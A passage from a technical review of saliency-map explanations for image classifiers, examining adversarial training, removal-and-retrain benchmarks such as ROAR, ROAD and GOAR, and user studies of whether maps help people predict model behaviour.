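Training data can also make a network smoother. Smilkov and colleagues reported sharper maps from networks trained on noisy images. But Mehrpanah and colleagues, in their later paper on complexity and faithfulness, found that Gaussian noise during training had a negligible effect on the high frequencies in the gradient. Adversarial training has a stronger effect. It searches for the small change to each training image that most increases the error, then trains the network on the altered image.

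*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) tested adversarial training with and without a smoothing block. The smoothing block blurs the feature maps after the first layer or residual block, mixes the blurred channels with learned weights, and adds the result to the unblurred maps. The tests used a small convolutional network for Fashion-MNIST, a WideResNet for CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-18 for ImageNette, an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet.

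They measured each network on 1,000 test images that all three versions classified correctly. Each cell gives the results for ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with smoothing:

| Measure | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the test set (%) | 89.9 / 79.9 / 80.3 | 90.9 / 80.5 / 80.8 | 96.3 / 70.8 / 66.6 |
| Accuracy under attack (%) | 9.5 / 67.7 / 66.8 | 4.8 / 54.3 / 53.9 | 1.6 / 12.2 / 13.5 |
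| Sparsity, raw gradient | 0.54 / 0.74 / 0.73 | 0.49 / 0.68 / 0.67 | 0.51 / 0.53 / 0.54 |
| Sparsity, integrated gradients | 0.77 / 0.83 / 0.82 | 0.61 / 0.71 / 0.71 | 0.63 / 0.66 / 0.67 |
| Output instability, raw gradient | 11.03 / 13.12 / 11.77 | 2.33 / 2.55 / 2.54 | 2.74 / 2.88 / 2.77 |
| Output instability, integrated gradients | 7.26 / 9.19 / 8.56 | 4.25 / 4.48 / 4.36 | 5.56 / 5.60 / 5.57 |

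The Gini index measures sparsity. It is 0 when all pixels have equal attributions and approaches 1 when a single pixel has all the attribution. Adversarial training raised it considerably on the two sets of small images but hardly at all on ImageNette. On ImageNette, the attack could change each pixel value by at most 1/255 of the pixel range, compared with 0.1 on the other datasets.

Bhusal and colleagues also tested how much the maps changed when they added Gaussian noise to the images. Adversarial training made the maps for noisy and clean images more alike on all three datasets, and smoothing increased the similarity further, most clearly on ImageNette.

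Adversarial training, however, made output instability worse everywhere. This measure divides the relative change in the map by the change in the network's outputs and takes the worst case among nearby images with the same predicted class. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that explanations can fluctuate even when the outputs barely move. But adversarial training also makes the outputs move less, which by itself raises the ratio. If an ordinary network's map changes by 20% when its outputs change by 2, the ratio is 0.1. If a robust network's map changes by 10% when its outputs change by 0.5, the ratio is 0.2, even though its map is steadier.

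Smoothing lowered the instability relative to adversarial training alone, but in these results it stayed above the level of ordinary training. However, a second table in the paper gives 4.16 instead of 4.36 for integrated gradients on CIFAR-10, which would be slightly better than ordinary training. Moving the block deeper into the CIFAR-10 network slightly increased the instability.

An ablation in the same paper suggests that many of these differences are due to chance. Bhusal and colleagues replaced the Gaussian filter with a plain average. By their description, the Gaussian filter for 28-pixel images has a three-by-three window and a standard deviation of 4.55 pixels. Its weights therefore range only from 0.109 to 0.115, while the plain average weights every pixel at 0.111, so networks trained with the two filters should behave almost identically. Yet their instability scores for integrated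 gradients on Fashion-MNIST were 8.56 and 10.18, a wider gap than the one between smoothing and no smoothing. The gains in sparsity are much too large to be explained by this kind of variation, but the smaller effects of smoothing on output stability may not appear consistently across repeated training runs.

Bhusal and colleagues also ran a removal test, which replaces the highest-ranked pixels with values estimated from their surroundings and measures the resulting drop. With the three kinds of training in the same order as before, the scores were:

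| Dataset | Raw gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.22 / 0.21 / 0.23 | 0.32 / 0.31 / 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.20 / 0.23 / 0.24 | 0.42 / 0.49 / 0.49 |
| ImageNette | 0.13 / 0.13 / 0.19 | 0.33 / 0.40 / 0.38 |

The scores mostly held steady or improved, but the three scores in each cell come from different networks. A larger drop can therefore mean either that the map highlights more important pixels or that the network is more sensitive to missing pixels.

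Bhusal and colleagues also asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate raw gradient maps for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 images from 1 to 5. Participants rated whether the map gave enough information to understand the decision, and the average was 2.08 for ordinary training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 with smoothing. They also rated whether they trusted the classification, and the averages were 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14, in the same order. When participants saw the three maps side by side, 58% found the smoothed network's map the easiest to understand, 27% chose the adversarial one and 15% the ordinary one.

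People clearly prefer the cleaner maps. Participants trusted the ordinary networks least, even though these were right about 90% of the time on these datasets and the others about 80%. The study did not test whether the maps helped anyone predict the network's answers or notice its mistakes.

### The trade-off between simplicity and faithfulness

Mehrpanah and colleagues studied the effect of activations more directly. They trained convolutional networks on several image datasets, changing only the $\beta$ of the softplus, and measured the expected frequency of the gradient maps described in the third section. The expected frequency rose with $\beta$ on every dataset, so sharper activations gave more speckled maps. Batch normalisation also raised the high frequencies considerably, while skip connections changed them slightly and depth had little effect. Transformers did not follow the pattern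 seen with activations, as one with ReLUs had a slightly lower expected frequency than one with a smoother activation.

Both activations and pooling therefore contribute to the speckle. The untrained ResNet-50 that Muzellec and colleagues examined also contained ReLUs, so its high frequencies could have come from either or both. Muzellec and colleagues isolated the effect of pooling by comparing it with average pooling, and Mehrpanah and colleagues isolated the effect of the activation by changing it.

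Smoother networks were also less accurate when trained until they stopped improving. The main comparisons avoid this difference by stopping all networks at the same modest accuracy, 60% on ImageNette and 70% on CIFAR-10. This makes the maps comparable but doesn't show how smooth the gradients of a fully trained, competitive network could be.

The explanation gap, their measure of lost faithfulness, compares each map with the same network's raw gradient. On ImageNette, in the paper's units, the results were:

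| Map | ReLU network: frequency | ReLU network: gap | Smooth network: frequency | Smooth network: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.202 | 0.000 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |

They conclude that training can produce smoother explanations without compromising faithfulness. This is true of the smooth network, but a raw gradient's gap is zero by definition for any network. If the aim is to explain the ReLU network, the right comparison is between 0.202 and 0.390, a gap of 0.188, which is nearly twice SmoothGrad's.

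Another way to handle the trade-off is to set a minimum acceptable faithfulness first. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* describes a measure called effective complexity, the lowest complexity that meets that minimum. This would rule out a very simple map that no longer describes the model, provided faithfulness is measured against the right model.

### Which network does the map explain?

A cleaner map from a retrained network shows that the speckle depends on training, but not that the original network's map was wrong. If adversarial training makes a classifier stop responding to scattered pixels, those pixels in the old map may have accurately reflected how the old classifier behaved.

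The smoothed adversarial network's saliency map also cannot replace the ordinary network's, because the two networks can classify the same image differently. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network is right on 90.9% of images and the smoothed adversarial one on 80.8%, so they disagree on at least 10.1%. The same calculation gives at least 29.7% on ImageNette. Even when both networks are right, they may rely on different features.

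A substitute made from the original weights, as with softplus or NoiseGrad, can stay much closer to the original network. How close it needs to be depends on the size of the change being explained. Suppose the difference between the two scores varies by at most 0.1 over the images of interest. The substitute then predicts any change in the original's score to within 0.1, which is accurate enough to explain a change of 2 but may give the wrong sign for a change of 0.05. The two networks' gradients at a single image can still be very different, as with the small but steep ripple in the third section.

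The user can check this agreement by running both networks on the image and on altered versions of it, such as one with the highlighted region blurred, and comparing how the scores change. SmoothGrad needs the same check because it also replaces the original score with a smoothed one.

The objection doesn't apply if the smoother network is the one deployed, because its raw gradient is then the exact gradient of the model in use. The remaining drawback is lower accuracy, which fell by about 10 to 30 percentage points in Bhusal and colleagues' experiments. Training a smoother network doesn't help someone auditing a classifier that is already in use.

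## Do the transformed maps find the pixels that matter?

An auditor who can't retrain a classifier still needs to check whether a saliency map of it is right. Removal tests offer a way to do this without relying on visual judgment. They delete the pixels a map ranks highest and measure how much accuracy the network loses, assuming that losing important pixels lowers accuracy more than losing unimportant ones. The results depend heavily on the deletion method. SmoothGrad-Squared far outperforms SmoothGrad in the best-known test but does worse than it in a later one.

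### Deletion without retraining

The removal test that takes the least compute replaces the chosen pixels with a fixed colour, usually the average colour of the dataset, and runs the original network on the result. A map is better if the network's accuracy falls faster as more pixels are replaced.

Photographs full of grey holes are unlike the images the network was trained on. Hooker and colleagues found that deleting a random 90% of the pixels cut the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on images with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to name the object had therefore survived, and the original network failed mainly because the damaged images differed from its training data. A map could do well in such a test merely because its holes make the images less like the training data than another map's holes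 do.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues built their benchmark, ROAR (short for "remove and retrain"), around this observation:

1. Train a ResNet-50 and compute a map for every training and test image.
2. In every image, replace the highest-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train five new networks from scratch on the altered training images, and average their accuracy on the altered test images.

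They compared 18 ways of ranking pixels on ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of birds) and Food 101 (photographs of dishes). Integrated gradients used a black reference input and 25 steps, and the methods that add noise used 15 copies. Two controls ignored the network altogether: a random ranking and a Sobel filter, which is a simple edge detector. On ImageNet, removing the top 90% gave these accuracies, where lower is better:

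| Ranking | Accuracy after removal (%) |
|---|---|
| Random | 63.53 |
| Sobel edge detector | 65.94 |
| Raw gradient | 66.75 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 |
| VarGrad | 10.41 |

The raw gradient, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and plain SmoothGrad all did worse than random guessing. On Birdsnap, deleting the 90% of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest lowered accuracy only from 66.65% to 65.02%, while deleting a random 90% lowered it to 38.12%. Hooker and colleagues conclude that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad are far more accurate than the other methods, and that SmoothGrad takes more computation than a single gradient without improving on it.

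The differences are much too large to be chance variation between training runs, but what they measure is less clear. The NeurIPS conference accepted Hooker and colleagues' paper after an extensive and controversial discussion.

### Signed rankings

Judging by its formulas, ROAR ranked the single maps and SmoothGrad by signed value, although people usually view such maps as absolute values. Removing the top 90% of pixels then leaves those with the most negative values, and the score is very sensitive to these pixels.

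A second test in the same paper makes it possible to check whether this matters. Keep-and-retrain, or KAR, keeps the highest-ranked pixels and removes the rest. Keeping the top 10% and removing the top 90% both leave a tenth of the image, from opposite ends of the ranking. On Birdsnap the retrained networks scored as follows:

| Ranking | Only the highest 10% remain (%) | Only the lowest 10% remain (%) |
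|---|---|---|
| Random | 37.24 | 38.12 |
| Raw gradient | 57.51 | 56.08 |
| Integrated gradients | 62.64 | 60.30 |
| SmoothGrad | 64.64 | 65.02 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 55.32 | 12.40 |
| VarGrad | 55.03 | 9.23 |

For the raw gradient, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, the highest- and lowest-ranked pixels are about equally useful, and far more useful than random pixels. We would expect this if large values of either sign mark informative pixels and the uninformative ones fall in the middle of the ranking. SmoothGrad seems to find the informative pixels but rank half of them last, so its terrible ROAR score is weak evidence that it misses them.

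Ranking pixels by size instead of signed value explains only part of the gap. When Hooker and colleagues squared the single maps, all of them did slightly better than random. Guided backpropagation gained the most, as accuracy after removing 90% of pixels fell by a further 8.43 percentage points, but it still did much worse than SmoothGrad-Squared.

SmoothGrad-Squared differs from SmoothGrad in two ways. It discards the sign, as squaring the finished SmoothGrad map would also do. It also squares the gradients before averaging them, so gradients of opposite sign don't cancel. Hooker and colleagues report results for squaring without averaging, but not for squaring after averaging, so their results don't show how much each difference contributes.

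### Pixels that are enough by themselves

SmoothGrad-Squared looks much worse under KAR, where higher accuracy is better because a good map keeps the pixels that the network can use. On ImageNet, keeping its top 10% of pixels gave 63.25% accuracy, no better than the 63.60% from a random 10%. It beat random pixels by 18 points on Birdsnap, and by 73.05% to 68.13% on Food 101. But plain SmoothGrad scored higher on all three datasets, with about 70% on ImageNet and 83.30% on Food 101.

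The pixels whose removal does the most damage are evidently not the best to keep. A likely reason is that SmoothGrad-Squared tends to rank whole objects highest. Removing the object leaves little to recognise, but keeping only a compact part of it may also leave too little. A random 10% of a 224 by 224 image is about 5,000 pixels spread over the whole scene. That is as many as in a 71 by 71 thumbnail, and people and networks can recognise most things in a thumbnail.

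Hooker and colleagues put less weight on KAR because the methods' scores fall within a narrow range, which makes the methods harder to tell apart. This makes KAR less useful for comparing methods, but it doesn't make the results wrong. ROAR can't replace KAR for someone who wants to know which pixels are enough to support a classification, because it tests removing pixels rather than keeping them.

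### The data and the model

Retraining deals with the unfamiliar look of the altered images, but it also changes what the test measures, because the new networks can use information that the original network ignored.

A linear model with three features shows the difference. Let the class be $s=1$ or $s=-1$, and let $n$ be a large random disturbance that affects all three features alike:

$$x_1 = 2s+n, \qquad x_2 = s+n, \qquad x_3 = n.$$

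Feature $x_3$ contains no information about the class by itself, but subtracting it cancels the disturbance. If every feature also has a little noise of its own, the best linear model is close to $x_1-x_3$, which equals $2s$. Its gradient is $(1, 0, -1)$, so it depends on $x_3$ as much as on $x_1$ and does not use $x_2$.

If we delete $x_3$ by setting it to its average, 0, the original model computes $2s+n$ and does little better than chance. A retrained model computes $x_1-x_2=s$ and makes no mistakes. Deletion without retraining correctly shows that the original model needs $x_3$, and ROAR correctly shows that the classification task can be done without it.

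Hooker and colleagues checked ROAR on a problem with the same structure. They generated 16 features that shared a disturbance, only four of them carrying information about the class, and fitted a linear model. Then they deleted the other 12 features first, as the worst possible ranking would suggest. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly. With ROAR, it did not fall until all 12 were gone, and they take this as evidence that retraining gives the right answer. But a least-squares model uses those 12 features to cancel the disturbance, just as the small model uses $x_3$, so the fall in accuracy without retraining reflects the model's real dependence on them.

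Redundant pixels cause a similar problem. If two pixels always have the same value and the network uses only one of them, deleting that one won't lower the accuracy of a retrained network, so a map that correctly highlights it gets no credit. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing several removal levels, since accuracy should drop sharply once all copies of the information are gone. The drop would show that the copies mattered as a group, but not which of them the original network had used.

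ROAR is thus closer to a test of where a dataset holds information about its labels than to a test of faithfulness. The two often give similar results because a well-trained network uses much of that information, but they can differ when the network has learned something odd, which is when a faithful map would be most useful.

### Class information in the shape of the holes

A retrained network can also learn from where the pixels were removed. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map highlights the object, so the test paints over it in grey. The retrained network then only has to detect which side is grey, so its accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score.

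They describe this with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask that marks the deleted pixels, and $x'$ the altered image. Then

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'\mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\mid x').$$

The left side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. For example, with two equally common classes and half a bit of information, the best achievable accuracy is between 75% and 89%. The first term on the right is the class information in the remaining pixel values, which the test is meant to measure. The second is the class information in the mask. The third is the class information the mask would add for someone who already had the altered image. If the grey pixels make the mask obvious, the third term is zero and does not offset the second.

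The leak can be large. Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on only the masks of CIFAR-10 images, without pixel values. With masks from integrated gradients averaged over noisy copies, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for a network that saw the full images. Such leakage could also explain some of the high accuracies that SmoothGrad and integrated gradients got on Birdsnap at both ends of the ranking.

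To hide which pixels were deleted, they replace each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. If the direct neighbours are all 0.6 and the diagonal ones all 0.3, the pixel becomes $4\times0.6/6 + 4\times0.3/12 = 0.5$. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, their values depend on each other, so the method solves for them together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network can't learn to detect the averages. This works well on photographs because neighbouring pixels are so similar. In CIFAR-10, the correlation between direct neighbours is 0.89.

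Changing the filling changed the winner. Rong and colleagues applied SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad to integrated gradients on CIFAR-10, deleted up to half the pixels and retrained. They deleted either the most important pixels first, as in ROAR, or the least important first, as in KAR:

| Filling | Order of deletion | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| Average colour | Most important first | Plain integrated gradients, VarGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared, SmoothGrad |
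| Average colour | Least important first | SmoothGrad, plain integrated gradients, SmoothGrad-Squared, VarGrad |
| Weighted neighbours | Either | SmoothGrad, plain integrated gradients, SmoothGrad-Squared, VarGrad |

SmoothGrad moves from last place to first when the filling hides which pixels were removed, and both squared methods fall behind plain integrated gradients. This reverses the main result of ROAR, at least for this dataset and this underlying method. With guided backpropagation as the underlying method, SmoothGrad-Squared is still among the best when the most important pixels are removed first.

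Hiding the holes also makes retraining largely unnecessary, because the altered images look less strange. Across eight methods, the rank correlation between results with and without retraining rose from 0.15 to 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first, and from 0.09 to 0.94 when the least important were removed first. Rong and colleagues call the version without retraining ROAD, for "remove and debias". It took 33 seconds per method on CIFAR-10, compared with 65 minutes for ROAR.

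Skipping the retraining also means that ROAD measures the original network, so in the three-feature example it would detect the reliance on $x_3$. ROAD may also favour signed maps. Deleting a pixel that counts against the correct class makes the network's answer more secure, so a map that ranks such pixels last has an advantage over a squared map, which has lost the signs. If ROAD's maps kept their signs, as ROAR's apparently did, this could partly explain SmoothGrad's good result.

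The two deletion orders agree much better under ROAD. Their rank correlation rose from about 0 to 0.58 without retraining, and to 0.61 with it. But on Food 101, agreement improved only with retraining and got slightly worse without it. Rong and colleagues count agreement in a test's favor, but tests that agree can share a bias. Perfect agreement would also be suspicious, because one order tests which pixels the network needs and the other tests which ones it can do without.

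### Removal tests and blurry masks

Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a bias that both benchmarks share. They used CUB-200, another collection of bird photographs, and compared two ways of deleting pixels without looking at any network. One deletes scattered random pixels and the other deletes a single random rectangle of the same total area. After retraining, the accuracies were:

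| Share deleted | Scattered pixels (%) | One rectangle (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.56 | 65.86 |
| 30% | 72.69 | 43.84 |
| 50% | 70.99 | 28.15 |
| 70% | 67.72 | 17.05 |
| 90% | 61.95 | 5.33 |

The rectangle is an outstanding explanation by ROAR's standards. Hooker and colleagues' best maps on Birdsnap, made by applying guided backpropagation to noisy copies of each photograph, left 5.2%. The rectangle uses no information about the network, yet its result is in the same range, though the match is partly luck because the networks and photographs were different.

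Deleting a scattered pixel loses little, because its neighbours hold nearly the same information. Deleting a rectangle removes most of the neighbours too. A rectangle that covers 90% of the picture must also be at least nine tenths as wide and as tall as the picture, so it always covers the middle, where the bird is.

Song and colleagues then blurred finished maps with a Gaussian filter one pixel wide and repeated the tests. They used three datasets, nine maps (some of them controls) and three removal levels, giving 81 comparisons. Blurring improved the score in 76 of them under ROAR and 78 under ROAD. Replacing each value with the largest one in its three-by-three neighbourhood improved the score in 74 and 76, respectively. These counts don't measure the size of the improvement, which was small in some cases. The comparisons also aren't independent, but a result this one-sided is unlikely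 to be due to chance. The main exception was Grad-CAM, whose maps are already so coarse that a little more blurring changes nothing.

They also measured the total variation of the masks, which counts how often neighbouring pixels differ and is low for blurry, clumpy masks. Before any blurring, a linear fit to total variation accounted for 82 to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy among methods, depending on the dataset and the removal level. This doesn't prove that clumpiness causes the score, because good maps might happen to be clumpy, but the rectangle shows that clumpiness alone can be enough for a good score.

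This matters for SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which tend to remove whole objects while the other methods remove scattered pixels. Song and colleagues plot both SmoothGrad-Squared and SmoothGrad squared after averaging, a comparison missing from ROAR, but they don't discuss how the two differ. Given the close fit, blurriness probably accounts for much of any gap between them.

### What processing can add to a map

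Blurring a finished map can't add information about the network. Song and colleagues derive this from the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. Let $A$ be the map, $Z$ the model and explanation method behind it, and $X$ the image. If $k$ is any processing step that uses only the finished map, then

$$I(Z;k(A)\mid X) \le I(Z;A\mid X).$$

If two networks have the same map for an image, they will also have the same blurred map, so blurring can hide a difference between the networks but can't reveal one that was absent from the original maps. The same is true of squaring a finished map, since gradients of 3 and −3 from two networks both become 9, and equal gradients stay equal.

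Yet the ROAR score can improve even when the processing removes all of the map's information about the network. Song and colleagues prove this with an image of two random black or white pixels, where the first pixel is the label and the second is irrelevant. ROAR deletes the first pixel if the map is $(2, 1)$, but if the map is $(1, 2)$ it deletes the second and leaves the label visible. If the processing replaces both maps with $(3, 2.9)$, ROAR always deletes the first pixel, and accuracy always falls to chance. The new map therefore gets a perfect score, even though it is the same whatever the network does.

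The example also shows the difference between data and model. If a badly trained network relied on the second pixel, $(1, 2)$ would be the faithful map, but it would get a lower ROAR score.

But the inequality limits only how much information a map contains, not how useful the map is. The average of ten noisy thermometer readings contains no more information than the readings themselves, but it is a better estimate of the temperature than any one of them. Blurring may likewise turn a speckled map into a better ranking of regions, for someone who cares about regions. Song and colleagues claim only that a better score is not in itself evidence of more information about the model, and that claim is correct.

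Squaring before averaging is different because it changes the gradients before they are combined into a map. Pixel B in the third section, whose gradient alternated between 3 and −3, got 0 from SmoothGrad and 9 from SmoothGrad-Squared. A pixel whose gradient is always 0 gets 0 from both, so the SmoothGrad-Squared map can't be recovered from the SmoothGrad map. Conversely, gradients of 3 and 3 have the same mean square as 3 and −3 but a different mean, so each map contains information about the network that the other lacks. Both also use gradients at inputs that the raw gradient map doesn't use.

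So the data processing inequality doesn't rule out that SmoothGrad-Squared got its ROAR score by finding the pixels that matter. But the score can't establish this, because blurrier masks would have raised it anyway. Song and colleagues recommend reporting total variation beside the score. A stricter control would blur the competing maps until their masks were as clumpy as SmoothGrad-Squared's, and then compare the scores.

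### Moving the image instead of deleting pixels

In *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2024) argue that tests should not delete whole pixels. Each remaining pixel keeps all its information, so accuracy may not fall at all if a few informative pixels survive. They show this with two classes of points, where each point has 64 features. Every feature averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a variance of 0.3. One feature is enough to classify about 97% of the points correctly, and six are enough for practically all of them. Deleting 90% of the features leaves about six, so it hardly lowers accuracy, whichever features are deleted. ROAR and the retrained version of ROAD gave the same result for the true gradient as for a gradient mixed with noise.

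GOAR changes all the features a little instead of deleting some of them:

1. Treat the map as a direction and subtract a multiple of it from the image, so that the image loses what the map says supports its class.
2. Add a little noise, and use a diffusion model (a network trained to remove noise from images) to turn the result back into something that looks like real data.
3. Retrain on the altered images and count the ones that the new network gets wrong.
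4. Repeat with larger multiples, and count every image that was wrong at least once.

In the 64-feature example, subtracting the true gradient makes the two classes overlap, while subtracting a noisy direction does this less well. GOAR distinguished the true gradient from the noisy direction. In the three-feature model, subtracting the gradient also makes the classes harder to separate. ROAR can't distinguish any of this model's rankings, because any two features are enough to recover $s$ and no single one is. Subtracting the model's gradient, $(1, 0, -1)$, from the images with $s=1$ and adding it to those with $s=-1$ turns all three features into $s+n$, so no new model can cancel the disturbance $n$.

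The diffusion step is essential. Without it, the retrained networks learned to recognise traces of the subtracted maps, much as they had learned from the holes in ROAR, and every method did worse than a random direction. However, the step slows the test, with all of CIFAR-10 taking three to four minutes to process. It also makes the result depend on the quality of the diffusion model, which may fail to remove smooth, low-frequency traces.

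Park and colleagues checked the benchmarks against a known answer. OpenXAI, a collection of tests for explanations, uses simple models such as logistic regression, whose weights anyone can read off. One of its measures, feature agreement, is the overlap between the features a method ranks highest and those with the largest true weights. A good benchmark should rank the methods in roughly the same order. The correlations between feature agreement and each benchmark's scores were:

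| Dataset | GOAR | ROAR | Eval-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (incomes) | 0.97 | −0.75 | −0.48 |
| HELOC (credit) | 0.95 | −0.63 | −0.52 |
| Synthetic data | 0.66 | −0.87 | −0.24 |

Eval-X is a variant of ROAR that measures all removals with one network, trained on inputs with random halves missing. On these tabular datasets, ROAR tended to rank the wrong methods above the right ones.

This is the most direct evidence against ROAR, but it comes from small tables rather than photographs, and the known answer is the weights of a linear model. Those weights are sensitivities, which the raw gradient and SmoothGrad return exactly, while integrated gradients returns contributions. Where the two rankings differ, as they did for the investor in the first section, feature agreement counts the ranking by contribution as a mistake, even though it correctly shows which features contributed most.

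The same preference may explain GOAR's results on real data. The raw gradient and SmoothGrad consistently ranked highest on both small images and tabular data, ahead of integrated gradients and gradient times input. Park and colleagues did not test SmoothGrad-Squared or VarGrad, and GOAR isn't well suited to them. A squared map has no negative values, so it shows how much each pixel matters but not which way to change its value.

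### Recent insertion and deletion scores

Despite these problems, recent papers mostly still use insertion and deletion on the original network, without retraining. On these tests, whether squaring helps depends on the architecture. In the scores of Muzellec and colleagues from the previous section, unfiltered SmoothGrad-Squared clearly beat SmoothGrad on ResNet-50 but did slightly worse on ConvNeXt. Only the network differed between those tests, so no single ranking of the methods is likely to hold for all networks.

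By 2026, the highest-scoring methods don't use gradients at all. In *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide each image into about 64 regions and search for the order of insertion that raises the class score fastest. The basic greedy version tries every remaining region at each step and adds the one that helps most. On images that the classifier CLIP ViT-L/14 classified correctly, greedy search scored 0.8431 on insertion, where 1 is the maximum. Starting the search from a good initial set of regions raised this to 0.8679. Gu and colleagues describe search methods in general as much stronger than the others they tested, which included the raw gradient.

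The comparison favours the search, because it optimises the same quantity that the test measures. A gradient map is made without reference to the test, so it would be surprising if it did as well. The search results are more useful for showing how high a score is possible with regions of that size. The search also takes about 4,000 runs of the network per image, while a raw gradient takes one forward and one backward pass.

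Optimising for insertion doesn't guarantee a good deletion score, either. On ResNet-101, the better starting set raised the insertion score slightly, from 0.8407 to 0.8478, but the deletion score got worse, rising from 0.1301 to 0.1420. On a second version of CLIP, the insertion score improved while the deletion score rose from 0.0462 to 0.0718. The regions that are enough to restore a prediction are again not quite the same as those whose removal destroys it, so anyone claiming that a map finds the important pixels needs to specify which kind they mean.

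## Do clearer maps help people understand or check a model?

Removal tests evaluate a map without anyone looking at it. A user study can measure whether people prefer a map, whether it helps them predict what the model will do, and whether it helps them notice a fault. Success on one of these measures doesn't guarantee success on the others. A radiologist might like a crisp map that outlines the lungs but still be unable to predict the model's answer for the next X-ray, or fail to notice that the model relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image.

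### What people prefer

The graduate students who rated maps for Bhusal and colleagues explained their choices by describing the ordinary network's maps as too noisy or as highlighting irrelevant pixels, and by praising the smoothed network's maps for matching the object better. But they could not know which pixels were irrelevant to the network. They could only compare each map with the image, so their ratings show how well the maps matched their expectations.

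Such preferences can also influence which methods researchers study. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) chose layer-wise relevance propagation over LIME partly because most people in their pilot studies preferred maps that follow the contours of objects.

### Predicting the model's answers

Alqaraawi and colleagues then tested whether these maps help people predict a network's output. They asked 64 people with technical backgrounds to predict whether VGG-16 would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 images. For each image, participants could study 12 similar training images and the network's outputs for them. Half the participants also saw saliency maps of these training images.

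Participants with maps predicted 60.7% of the answers correctly, compared with 55.1% for those without (p = 0.045). The difference is less than one extra image in 14, and the maps account for about 6% of the variation in scores ($\eta^2 = 0.063$). The maps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. Participants listed the features they thought the network used. In the group with maps, 83.9% of these features were on or near the animal, such as ears and legs, compared with 54.6% in the other group. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that this focus may draw attention away from properties that a map can't easily show, such as contrast or lighting.

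Participants also trusted the network too much. They expected it to be right 67.3% of the time, but it was right on only six of the 14 images. They correctly predicted its errors 46.9% of the time when it detected an animal that wasn't there and 36.7% of the time when it missed one. The paper's conclusion gives 49.2% and 43.8% instead, which seem to be the figures for the group that saw maps. If so, the group without maps scored about 45% and 30%, and nearly all the benefit of the maps came from images that the network got wrong. That would be encouraging, but Alqaraawi and colleagues point out that the study's design doesn't support firm conclusions about different types of answer.

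Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, compared several gradient methods. They recruited 1,150 people online and, after screening, analysed data from about 240 for each of three tasks, with roughly 30 people per method. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's answers and a map for each, then predicted the model's answers for seven new images without maps. Hiding the maps during the test kept them from simply giving away the answer.

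In the first task, a biased model told huskies from wolves by the background. In the second, a model distinguished two plant families by fine details of their leaves. In the third, a ResNet-50 often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table shows participants' accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who saw no maps, so 1 means no benefit:

| Map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
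| Raw gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion (hiding patches of the image) | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Control map that ignores the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Colin and colleagues call SmoothGrad the most useful method overall. It was the only method that helped significantly more than no map in both the husky and leaf tasks, although Grad-CAM had a higher average across the two. The type of map had a medium effect in the husky task ($\eta^2 = 0.089$) and a small one in the leaf task ($\eta^2 = 0.042$). No method helped significantly in the fox task.

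The evidence that SmoothGrad is more useful than the raw gradient is weaker than it looks. In the husky task, SmoothGrad was significantly better than no map and the raw gradient was not, but this doesn't show that the two methods differ from each other. People who used the raw gradient also improved with practice. In the first round they scored 53.9%, slightly below the 55.7% scored by people without maps. By the third round they scored 73.3%, about the same as people using integrated gradients and five points below those using SmoothGrad, while people without maps scored 62.9%. Participants may have needed more examples to learn to read the speckle.

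Colin and colleagues suggest that the best map depends on the size of the features the model uses. A raw gradient map breaks a large patch of snow into many specks, which makes the model's rule hard to see, but it suits leaf veins because they are already thin. Grad-CAM's blocks show snow well but are too coarse for veins. This explanation fits the results, though Colin and colleagues proposed it after seeing them.

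The fox task may have failed because a saliency map shows which regions influence the model's output but not which features of those regions matter. Smoothing can't add that information. If a map highlights the ears of both foxes, the viewer doesn't know whether the model responds to their shape, size or colour. Colin and colleagues found that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. The automatic faithfulness scores described in the previous section did not predict how useful the maps were.

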